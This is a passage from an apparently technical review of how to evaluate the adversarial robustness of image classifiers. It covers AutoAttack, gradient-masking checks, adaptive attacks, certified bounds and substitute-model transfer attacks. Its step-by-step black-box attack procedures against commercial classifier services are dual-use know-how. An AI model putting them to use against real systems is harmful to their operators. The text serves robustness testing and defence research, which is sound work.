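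APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, the first checks come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size and the best loss have both stayed the same since then. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The tester chooses only the total number of steps.

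### Changing the loss

The usual loss can leave an attack with no gradient to follow. A network first computes a score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct label has a score of 10 and the other two have 7 and 2. The correct label's probability is then about 0.95. If the network multiplied all its scores by 100, it would still give every image the same label, so it would be no more robust. But the correct label's probability would be so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic would round the gradient of the loss to zero, and PGD couldn't move.

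Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in nearly this state. Simply dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. As a general remedy, they propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_w is the highest score of any wrong label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 2) = −0.375 before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive when a wrong label has the highest score.

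Across 43 robust networks, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than improving the search did. With the usual loss, the best fixed version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8%, and APGD reduced it to 54.0%. APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.5%. A simpler loss, the difference z_w − z_y, did nearly as well on average (49.5%), but on some networks it was up to 21 points worse than DLR.

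### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack. All its settings are fixed, so the result depends much less on the tester's skill or on how hard they try to break their own model.

| Attack | What it searches for | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | The highest loss within the limit | 100 steps |
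| Targeted APGD with a version of DLR | An altered image that gets a chosen wrong label | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | The smallest alteration that produces a chosen wrong label | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| Square | Any error, using output scores and no gradients | 5,000 queries |

On CIFAR-10, nine labels cover every possible wrong answer, but on ImageNet they cover fewer than 1% of them.

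The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images where all the earlier ones failed. An image therefore counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, as in the earlier example of 100 images.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. Some of those papers had tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and don't present it as the strongest possible attack.

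*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop for each input. Each of these features can make standard attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a model that meets these rules. One network had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. More than 10 points of that reduction came from Square, which ran after the white-box attacks. When Croce and colleagues ran Square with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks.

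### Signs that the attack has failed

That warning automates one of several checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018 and Carlini and colleagues expanded in 2019.

| What should happen | What it means if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| PGD causes more errors than a single gradient step | PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum, or its step size is wrong |
| White-box attacks beat transfer and query attacks, with few exceptions on individual images | The gradients are misleading the white-box attack |
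| Errors increase as the perturbation limit grows | The attack can't use the extra freedom |
| Accuracy reaches zero when there is no limit | The attack is broken, since it could have replaced the image with one of another class |
| Random search finds no errors on images that survived the gradient attack | Adversarial examples are common near the image, but the gradients don't lead to them |

For the last check, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random alterations per image, and Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000.

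A failed check shows that the measured robustness is unreliable, but not how robust the model is. To find that out, researchers need to repair the attack and measure again. Passing every check doesn't prove robustness either. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the 2018 list as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise.

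The checks can miss imbalanced gradients. An attack that maximises z_w − z_y can either raise the wrong label's score, z_w, or lower the correct label's score, z_y. Suppose lowering the correct score has a gradient of (5, −5) and raising the wrong score has a gradient of (−1, 1). The sum is (4, −4), so the attack follows the first gradient even if it soon stops making progress that way and the opposite direction would have led to an error. PGD may still beat FGSM and the query attacks, so comparing their results gives little sign of the problem.

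Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, designed an attack that explores the two terms separately. They found the problem in 6 of 17 defence models and lowered the measured robustness of those models by about 2% more than the best single attack they had tried before, so the effect was small in most cases. However, Talluri credits this attack with beating AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models, so AutoAttack's combination of attacks doesn't remove the problem.

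### Attacks designed for one defence

Designing an adaptive attack starts with working out why a particular defence might make existing attacks fail. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can make gradients unreliable for an attacker, and propose a way to overcome each.

- Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attack runs this step normally but uses a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the step barely changes the image, the approximation can simply be the image itself. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
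- Some make random choices, so that a gradient from one run is unreliable in the next. The attack averages gradients over many runs, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).
- Some run a long loop on every input, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attack describes the image with a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged, and searches over those variables.

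They used these methods to review nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The two that held up were forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, and a variant kept 15% at about half that limit.

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year, partly with the query attack SPSA. The table combines some results from both papers.

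| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more typical ones, CIFAR-10 | 75% | Below 10% | SPSA |
| Denoising network before the classifier, ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD on both networks together |
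| PGD adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | Just under 47% | SPSA added to PGD |

Against the adversarially trained network, PGD failed and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images. This is good evidence that PGD had found most of the errors, though Uesato and colleagues call it far from conclusive.

Adding a second defence to adversarial training can reduce robustness, as it did with thermometer encoding. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the original evaluation, a transfer attack lowered accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack left it at 80%, which suggested that the white-box result overestimated robustness. Under BPDA, the combined defence was less robust than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoding had also weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to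 resist a strong one.

An adaptive attack may also need a different objective. One detector flagged images to which a generative model assigned low likelihood, and it caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples with a 1% false alarm rate on clean images. Uesato and colleagues added that likelihood to the attack's objective, so that the attack searched for images that were both misclassified and likely under the generative model. The detector caught none of these images at the same false alarm rate.

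By 2020, researchers commonly tried adaptive attacks on their own new defences, but this didn't prevent overestimates of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated. RobustBench is more optimistic, holding that a standard test is mostly accurate once the rules exclude the difficult kinds of model. The two positions are compatible for plain adversarially trained networks, but a defence outside those rules needs its own attack.

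### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent defences have failed for the same reasons as earlier ones. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it before classification, hoping to remove the adversarial alteration too. According to Talluri's review, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that its robustness collapses when the attack computes the gradients correctly and samples the random choices properly. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this. Xiao and colleagues independently found the same.

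Talluri also describes a 2025 benchmark in which language-model agents tried to break published defences without help. The agents broke up to 75% of the defences in simplified exercises but at most 21% in the original research code. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so current ones could probably break more than 21%.

Another proposal is to change the images instead of the attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, gave 1% of CIFAR-10 training images a plausible wrong label, choosing images already near a decision boundary. After PGD adversarial training, an alteration within 8/255 restored the original label for 91.1% of the planted images that the network had learned to mislabel, whereas the attack succeeded on only 36.8% of ordinary images.

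The comparison is uneven because a planted label contradicts what the network learns from similar images and should be easy to reverse. The result shows that a network with a respectable average can have extremely fragile points, but not how many there are among correctly labelled images.

### Testing the noise-and-filter preprocessor

The preprocessor that Stalder and colleagues combined with adversarial training in 2026 is a good example of a defence that needs adaptive testing. It first adds random noise to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of about 46 on a 0 to 255 scale, several times the attacker's limit of 8. It then repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which smooths noise but preserves edges by averaging nearby pixels of similar colour. They argue that noise helps when adversarial examples lie in thin strands that a random shift will miss, and that filtering helps when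 the examples lie far from typical images.

The noise breaks the RobustBench rule against random choices, and it can weaken query attacks as well as gradient attacks. Square's failure to find extra errors is therefore less reassuring than usual. Stalder and colleagues also ran a version of AutoAttack that uses EOT, with these results:

| WideResNet | Filter passes in training / use | AutoAttack, no preprocessor | AutoAttack, with preprocessor | EOT version, with preprocessor |
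|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-4, 400 epochs | 10 / 50 | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| 28-10, 400 epochs | 10 / 50 | 61.6% | 68.6% | 63.7% |
| 28-10, 400 epochs | 20 / 80 | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| 28-10, 2,400 epochs | 20 / 80 | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |

EOT removed more than half of the apparent gain in the first two rows and about a quarter to a third in the last two.

They also designed an attack that skips the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone. Under this attack, the preprocessor still raised accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard limit, but it lost much of its advantage at larger limits, so they suspect gradient masking.

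Some of the gain is probably real, but the attacks were fairly weak. The custom attack ran for at most 10 steps, and a separate PGD attack with EOT averaged only two random draws per step. Talluri suggests at least 50 draws when evaluating random defences. The custom attack also treats the filtered clean image as the average of the filtered noisy ones, which is only approximately true because the filter isn't linear. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that masking also hindered the attack used in training, as happened with thermometer encoding. A stronger test would increase the steps and draws until accuracy stopped falling. Until someone runs that test, Stalder and colleagues' best result of 73.0% under EOT is a provisional upper bound.

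### Certified lower bounds

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit changes the model's prediction on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have a certificate and that the model classifies correctly. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy within that limit, and it holds whether the attacker has the weights, sends queries or uses a method not yet invented.

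One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the model's scores can change, the approach that *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews. A network has a Lipschitz constant K if moving the image by some ℓ2 distance never moves the list of scores by more than K times that distance. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·K times the distance. If the correct label leads the next one by m, no alteration shorter than

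r = m / (√2·K)

can change the prediction. With K = 1 and a lead of 0.3, r is about 0.21, or 54/255. This certifies the image at a limit of 36/255 but not at 72/255, although there may be no adversarial example at the larger limit either.

To find a value for K, one can multiply the largest stretch that each layer can cause. Three layers that each at most double a distance give K = 8, even if no real alteration gets the full stretch from all three. For ordinary deep networks this estimate is usually far too high to be useful, so designers build networks whose layers can't stretch distances at all. The restriction costs accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists these results for two earlier CIFAR-10 networks:

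| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |

LipNeXt beats both on every measure except the last, where AOL's 49.0% is higher. Enlarging LipNeXt further with extra data raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

The best adversarially trained networks have much higher measured accuracy, about 94% on clean images and 74% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest limit in the table. However, neither test includes the other, because each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. Better proofs can also only raise the certified figures, while better attacks can only lower the accuracy measured under attack.

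Randomised smoothing produces certificates for networks of any design. It classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the network assigns this label with probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no alteration with ℓ2 length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that length is 0.58. Since p is estimated from samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

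Classifying so many copies is slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that speeds up certification nearly tenfold and certifies more images than standard smoothing. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that an image can typically still be altered beyond its certified limit without people noticing.

A certificate covers only the image it was computed for, so certified accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee anything about the next image a user sends. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network, at an ℓ2 limit of 0.141, had a certified accuracy of 36.0% in exact arithmetic but 27.5% at best after allowing for rounding errors. The software that produces the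 proofs can be wrong too. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

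## Testing with substitute models and transferred examples

Few classifiers in use have a certificate of robustness, so testers rely mostly on attacks. Most strong attacks use the target's own gradient, but a transfer attack uses the gradient of a substitute model. An attacker who can't see the target's weights can therefore use it. It is also useful to a tester who can see them, because gradient masking in the target doesn't affect the substitute's gradients.

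### Learning a substitute from labels

An attacker can build a substitute without the target's training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by a company called MetaMind. The service had chosen the architecture and trained the network automatically, and it returned one label per image and nothing else. The attack went as follows:

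1. Collect a small seed set of plausible inputs. In one version, these were 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on these pairs.
5. For each input, find the direction in which the substitute's score for the target's label rises, move every pixel by 0.1 in that direction (on a scale from 0 to 1), and add the result to the set.
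6. Return to step 3 with the larger set.

In symbols, step 5 turns the set S into

S ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_O(x)(x)) : x in S }

where O(x) is the target's label for x, F_O(x) is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is 0.1. The new inputs lie in directions where the substitute's answer is changing, so the target's labels there help to locate its decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues had also tried random noise around the seeds, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it.

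The set doubles in every round, so six rounds turn 100 inputs into 6,400. The substitute that started from the trackpad digits then classified only 67.0% of the MNIST test images correctly, against about 95% for the target. Even so, 78.7% of the FGSM examples made on it with ε = 0.3 fooled the target, as did 84.2% of those made on a substitute that started from 150 MNIST test images. A substitute can evidently be a poor classifier and still have a boundary close enough to the target's for adversarial examples to transfer.

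Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, though their results could also be read as showing a larger one. Against a target they had trained themselves, with ε = 0.4, attacks using substitutes with convolutional layers had success rates of 61% to 76%, compared with 43% to 54% for substitutes without them. The most successful substitute had the same architecture as the target.

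Doubling the set each round soon requires many queries, so the attacker can instead extend only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round after the third. This cuts the total for ten rounds from 102,400 queries to 3,600. Against digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services, attacks using 800 queries succeeded 96.2% and 88.9% of the time, respectively. Those models were simple even for 2016 (Amazon's was a logistic regression), and 0.3 is a large change, so these rates don't show how well the attack would work on current services. The procedure still works in principle. Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can make any number of adversarial examples without querying the target again, which is a lasting advantage over attacks that query it for each input.

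### Why the examples transfer

Two networks with different weights tend to have gradients that point in similar directions, and fairly weak agreement is enough for adversarial examples to transfer between them. The networks could in theory have unrelated adversarial examples.

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image and h the gradient of the substitute's. FGSM on the substitute adds ε·sign(h) to the image. If the target's loss is close to linear, it changes by

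ε · Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(hᵢ)

Suppose that every entry of g has the same size m and that g and h agree in sign on a share p of the n numbers in the image. The change is then ε·m·n·(2p − 1). This is the full white-box effect when p = 1 and zero, as for random noise, when p = 0.5. When p = 0.6, the attack keeps a fifth of the white-box effect, which can be enough to fool an undefended network.

Papernot and colleagues tested whether the signs of the substitute's and target's gradients were independent. Their test statistic was 596 for two random sign patterns and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes paired with their target. The signs agreed most often in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and agreement increased as the substitute trained. Substitutes whose examples transferred less well agreed with the target in fewer places.

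Adversarial examples are usually thought to transfer because networks trained for the same task rely on some of the same features, so an alteration that disrupts a shared feature harms them all. Transfer is also more likely when the region of adversarial examples around an image has more dimensions, because it is then more likely to overlap with another model's region. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites a 2017 estimate that transferable adversarial examples can fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions.

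Cox and Bunzel also summarise an analysis by Demontis and colleagues, who linked transfer to the size of the target's gradients, the alignment between the two models' gradients, and the variability of the substitute's loss surface. Successful adversarial training shrinks the target's gradients, which corresponds to a smaller m in the formula. The other two quantities depend on the substitute, so a target's resistance to attacks from one substitute is weak evidence that it will resist attacks from another.

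### Adversarial training on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues then attacked MNIST networks that they had adversarially trained with FGSM. They tested two perturbation limits in training and two perturbation sizes in the attack. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that caused an error.

| Training ε | Attack ε | White-box examples, on the target | Substitute's examples, on the target | Substitute's examples, on the substitute |
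|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% | 94.91% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% | 99.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% | 93.55% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% | 99.48% |

In the top row, a tester with full access to the weights would have reported an error rate of about 10%, while an attacker with access only to labels caused almost four times as many errors. Training had made the network's gradient misleading near each image, but the substitute's gradient didn't have this problem. Raising the attack size to 0.4 increases both error rates but leaves a gap of 28 percentage points, so a longer step in the wrong direction doesn't fix the white-box attack.

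When the network is trained at 0.3 and attacked at the same size, both attacks nearly always fail, and the transfer attack succeeds more often by less than half a percentage point. At an attack size of 0.4, the same network makes almost three times as many errors on white-box examples as on transferred ones. One would expect the white-box attack to be stronger if the gradient works. A test at a single attack size could therefore have missed masking that was present or failed to show that it was absent.

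Training against larger changes does not reliably stop the black-box attack, although Papernot and colleagues took the last two rows to mean that it does. When Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with FGSM at 0.3, one of them had an error rate of 3.7% on white-box FGSM examples and 29.3% on FGSM examples made using a different architecture. Their substitutes had learned from the full MNIST training set, whereas Papernot and colleagues' had learned from synthetic inputs, so the 1.31% may reflect a weak substitute as much as a robust target. Papernot and colleagues also did not try a multi-step attack, which usually defeats networks trained on FGSM at large limits.

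They found a larger gap with defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network to have small gradients around the training images. White-box FGSM relies on those gradients, so it mostly failed. The substitute had normal gradients, and adversarial examples crafted on it fooled the distilled network at every setting tested.

### Multi-step training restores the expected order

Mądry and colleagues ran the corresponding test on their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 8/255:

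| Source of the gradient | PGD steps | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 87.3% |
| The target itself | 20 | 45.8% |
| The target itself | 7 | 50.0% |
| A copy trained the same way from a different random start | 7 | 64.2% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 7 | 86.0% |

Here the white-box attack is clearly the strongest. With the same number of steps, it produces an error rate 14 percentage points higher than the best transfer attack does. Similarly, accuracy on MNIST was 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack and 95.7% under the same attack transferred from an independent copy of the model.

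In the bottom row, examples from the ordinary copy lowered the robust network's accuracy by only 1.3 points, so a tester who used only that substitute would have wrongly judged the network almost immune. Examples from an FGSM-trained copy were no more effective, leaving accuracy at 86.3%. Those from a smaller PGD-trained network reduced it to 72.1%, which was still a smaller drop than the exact copy produced.

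Examples from the PGD-trained network also transferred poorly to an ordinary network, leaving it with 79.7% accuracy, while examples from another ordinary copy reduced its accuracy to 0%. In these experiments, a substitute worked best when it had the same kind of training as the target.

Making the PGD-trained network wider improved its accuracy more against transferred examples than against a white-box attack. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 50.0% under the seven-step white-box attack, and from 57.7% to 64.2% on examples transferred from a copy of the same size.

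### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps the model from weakening the attack used to train it, and takes less computation than PGD. For each batch, the algorithm randomly picks either the model in training or one of a set of other models whose weights stay fixed, and uses it to make single-step adversarial examples from half the images. The model in training can't influence the fixed models' gradients, so it can lower the loss on their examples only by classifying them correctly.

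Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a limit of 16/256. To measure transfer, they ran 20 attacks from models that had played no part in the training and reported the error rate under the most effective one:

| Inception v3 trained on | Clean error | White-box error, one step | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Its own adversarial examples as well | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
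| Its own and those of two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Its own and those of three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Ensemble training is the best of the three kinds of training against transfer attacks, although it looks like a step backwards on the white-box results alone. The third fixed model adds very little, which supports the view that the benefit comes from separating the attack from the model in training rather than from the variety of examples. On the larger Inception ResNet v2, the worst transfer error fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, with a clean error of 20.2%.

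The method also reduced gradient masking. On Inception v3, a single-step attack reached 13% to 18% of an iterative attack's loss, compared with 7% before and 19% for an ordinary network. But the new networks remained about as vulnerable as the old one to white-box attacks that take several gradient steps, or that take a random step before the gradient step.

The theory behind the method implies protection only against attacks similar to those used in training. It bounds the difference between the average loss on training attacks and on a new attack by a measure of how much the attacks differ, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. In the 2017 tests, single-step examples transferred best, while multi-step examples transferred poorly, probably because they fit the substitute model too closely. The defence therefore faced mostly attacks like those it had trained on. Researchers soon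 developed multi-step attacks that transferred better.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) adds a running sum of gradients to the multi-step attack:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attack then steps along the sign of gₜ₊₁, with μ = 1 in the best-known version. Gradient directions that recur over many steps build up, while those specific to one point on the substitute's loss surface tend to cancel. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) also resizes and pads the image at random before computing gradients, so that the alteration can't depend on exact pixel positions. Combining this with momentum raised the average success rate against six models, including the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, from 66.4% to 73.0%.

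Later work still uses the idea of training on other models' examples. *PubDef* (2023) trains a classifier against transfer attacks from a small set of public models, since these are the substitutes an attacker can most easily get. Its protection depends on how well those models represent the ones attackers use.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A contest at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a machine-learning conference, tested these defences against attacks from competing teams. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 images resembling ImageNet's, with perturbation limits between 4/255 and 16/255. The attacks couldn't query the defences.

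The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 won the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were deliberately easy, and the network's accuracy on the clean versions was 97.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so attackers could use its gradients, and most of the final defences built on it.

The overall winner among 107 teams, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), instead used a denoising network to remove alterations before classification. The network was trained on 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on several models at once. The final entry averaged the output scores of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. It also scored 95.3% on average, but its accuracy under the most damaging attack was only 11.8%.

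*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the official report, gives 53.6% as the best worst-case score of any defence. That defence altered each image at random before passing it to an ensemble-trained network. Its score held even against attacks that directly targeted the network's released weights, though these attacks did not target the random step. Ranking by average accuracy favoured a defence that failed badly against the strongest attack on it, which is the one a real attacker would choose.

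The momentum attack won both attack tracks. For the untargeted track, the attackers combined the output scores of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and attacked all eight at once. They had found that it helped to include substitutes trained like the target, as it did in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

High scores in the contest didn't imply white-box robustness. The second-placed team put random resizing and padding in front of the ensemble-trained network. Accuracy fell to 0% in the previous section's white-box tests of both this technique and denoising before classification. The winner of the following year's contest, which was also black-box, had a better record against white-box attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the TRADES loss, reports that networks trained with it came first out of about 2,000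 submissions. Fooling them took changes 11.4% larger on average than fooling the runner-up.

### Adversarially trained models as substitutes

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training makes a model a better or a worse substitute. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers with "free" adversarial training and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they used eight substitutes and sixteen larger targets, half of each adversarially trained, with 2,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 16/255. These are the targets' average accuracies:

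| Substitute | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made with adversarially trained substitutes were more effective against both groups. Awad and colleagues warn that every published robust model could help attackers against other models, putting the whole ecosystem at risk. They suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on meaningful parts of an object, which other networks also use. In their example, the robust version of a network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responded to the texture of its feathers.

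Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite with their adversarially trained Inception v3. The two findings are compatible, because masked gradients had weakened the examples made on that network. Awad and colleagues trained with a perturbation limit of only 2/255, where the loss is much closer to linear and masking is less likely. A tester therefore needs to know whether a substitute's gradients are masked, as well as whether it has had adversarial training.

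The 2025 result has limits. The attack changed pixels by eight times as much as the targets had been trained to withstand. Under a white-box PGD attack at 5/255, none of the 36 robust models kept more than 12.8% accuracy, so the 13.2% in the table doesn't show a transfer attack finding errors that a white-box attack would miss. The robust targets also had lower clean accuracy, 64.3% on average against 78.3% for the ordinary ones. Relative to clean accuracy, attacks made with robust substitutes lowered both groups' accuracy by about 51 points, so the robust targets no longer appear weaker. The difference between substitutes remains, since attacks made with ordinary ones lowered the robust targets' accuracy by only 16 points.

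In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with nine transfer attacks on 181 models and the usual perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They took the robust models from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of substitute added to the target's error rate, averaged over the nine attacks. The robust substitute was of middling strength.

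| Substitute | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, robust target | ImageNet, ordinary target | ImageNet, robust target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Robust | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Robust substitutes are much worse than ordinary ones for attacking ordinary targets, contrary to what Awad and colleagues found. They are better for attacking robust targets, especially with the strongest attacks. The best attack using an ordinary substitute raised the error of robust CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 percentage points, while the best using a robust substitute raised it by 17.2. Most published transfer benchmarks use only ordinary substitutes, so they understate the danger to robust models, in this case by a factor of almost four.

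The perturbation limit probably explains much of the disagreement about ordinary targets. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a change of 16/255 can damage an image's content enough to confuse almost any classifier. At that limit, plain PGD on a robust transformer fooled ordinary ImageNet classifiers 78.5% of the time, while PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other architectures 6.2% of the time. At 4/255, few examples transferred even between models with the same architecture. Examples made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one on 5.6% of images, and examples made on the ordinary one fooled the robust one on 0.4%.

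How strongly the substitute was adversarially trained may also matter. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes using slightly robust substitutes as an accepted way to make targeted examples that transfer, and its own tests with lightly adversarially trained networks support this. Awad and colleagues' networks, trained at 2/255, are closer to this description than the models on RobustBench.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested four robust ImageNet classifiers against each other, with perturbations limited to 4/255 and using only images that all four classified correctly. PGD examples made on one classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for white-box PGD. A more elaborate transfer attack raised this only to 5.9%. Robust classifiers do seem to share some weaknesses, since their gradients concentrate on similar parts of the picture, but at this limit transfer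 attacks miss most of the failures that white-box attacks find.

Their more alarming result, an 80.4% success rate for examples transferred between defences that clean up the image before classification, comes from a setting that is easier for the attacker. The attacker had access to the exact classifier that all of those defences used, and that classifier had no adversarial training.

If matching the target's training helps the attacker, an operator might want to hide whether a model is robust. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much this secrecy helps. For one strong attack on ImageNet, an openly robust model has an error rate of 36.4%. An operator who hides the choice of model and uses an ordinary one about a fifth of the time can lower this to 36.1%. The largest benefit for any attack was about one percentage point, so secrecy is a poor substitute for a more robust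 model.

### Choosing substitutes for a test

The most useful substitute is usually a second copy of the target, trained with the same recipe from a different random start. It represents an attacker who knows everything about the model except its weights. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, examples transferred from such a copy reduced the target's accuracy more than those from any other substitute. Training the copy doubles the compute required, which may be impractical for a large model.

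Public robust models with other architectures are the next choice, along with at least one ordinary model. The tester has little reason to insist on the most robust ones. Fenaux and colleagues ranked the robust CIFAR-10 models, used one from each tenth of the ranking as a substitute, and found no consistent relation between a substitute's robustness and the success of its adversarial examples. If the threat model lets the attacker query the target, the tester should also train a substitute on the target's labels, as Papernot and colleagues did.

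Cox and Bunzel suggest a more formal way to get variety, which is to choose substitutes by their centred kernel alignment (CKA) with the target. CKA runs the same inputs through two networks and measures how far they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The score goes from 0 to 1, and most pairs of convolutional networks fall between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two substitutes, preferably five or more, with at least one scoring above roughly 0.55 against the target and at least one below roughly 0.35. Adversarial examples from similar substitutes should transfer best, and those from dissimilar ones may expose errors that the others miss. The proposal is plausible, but Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, and the thresholds would need adjusting for other kinds of network.

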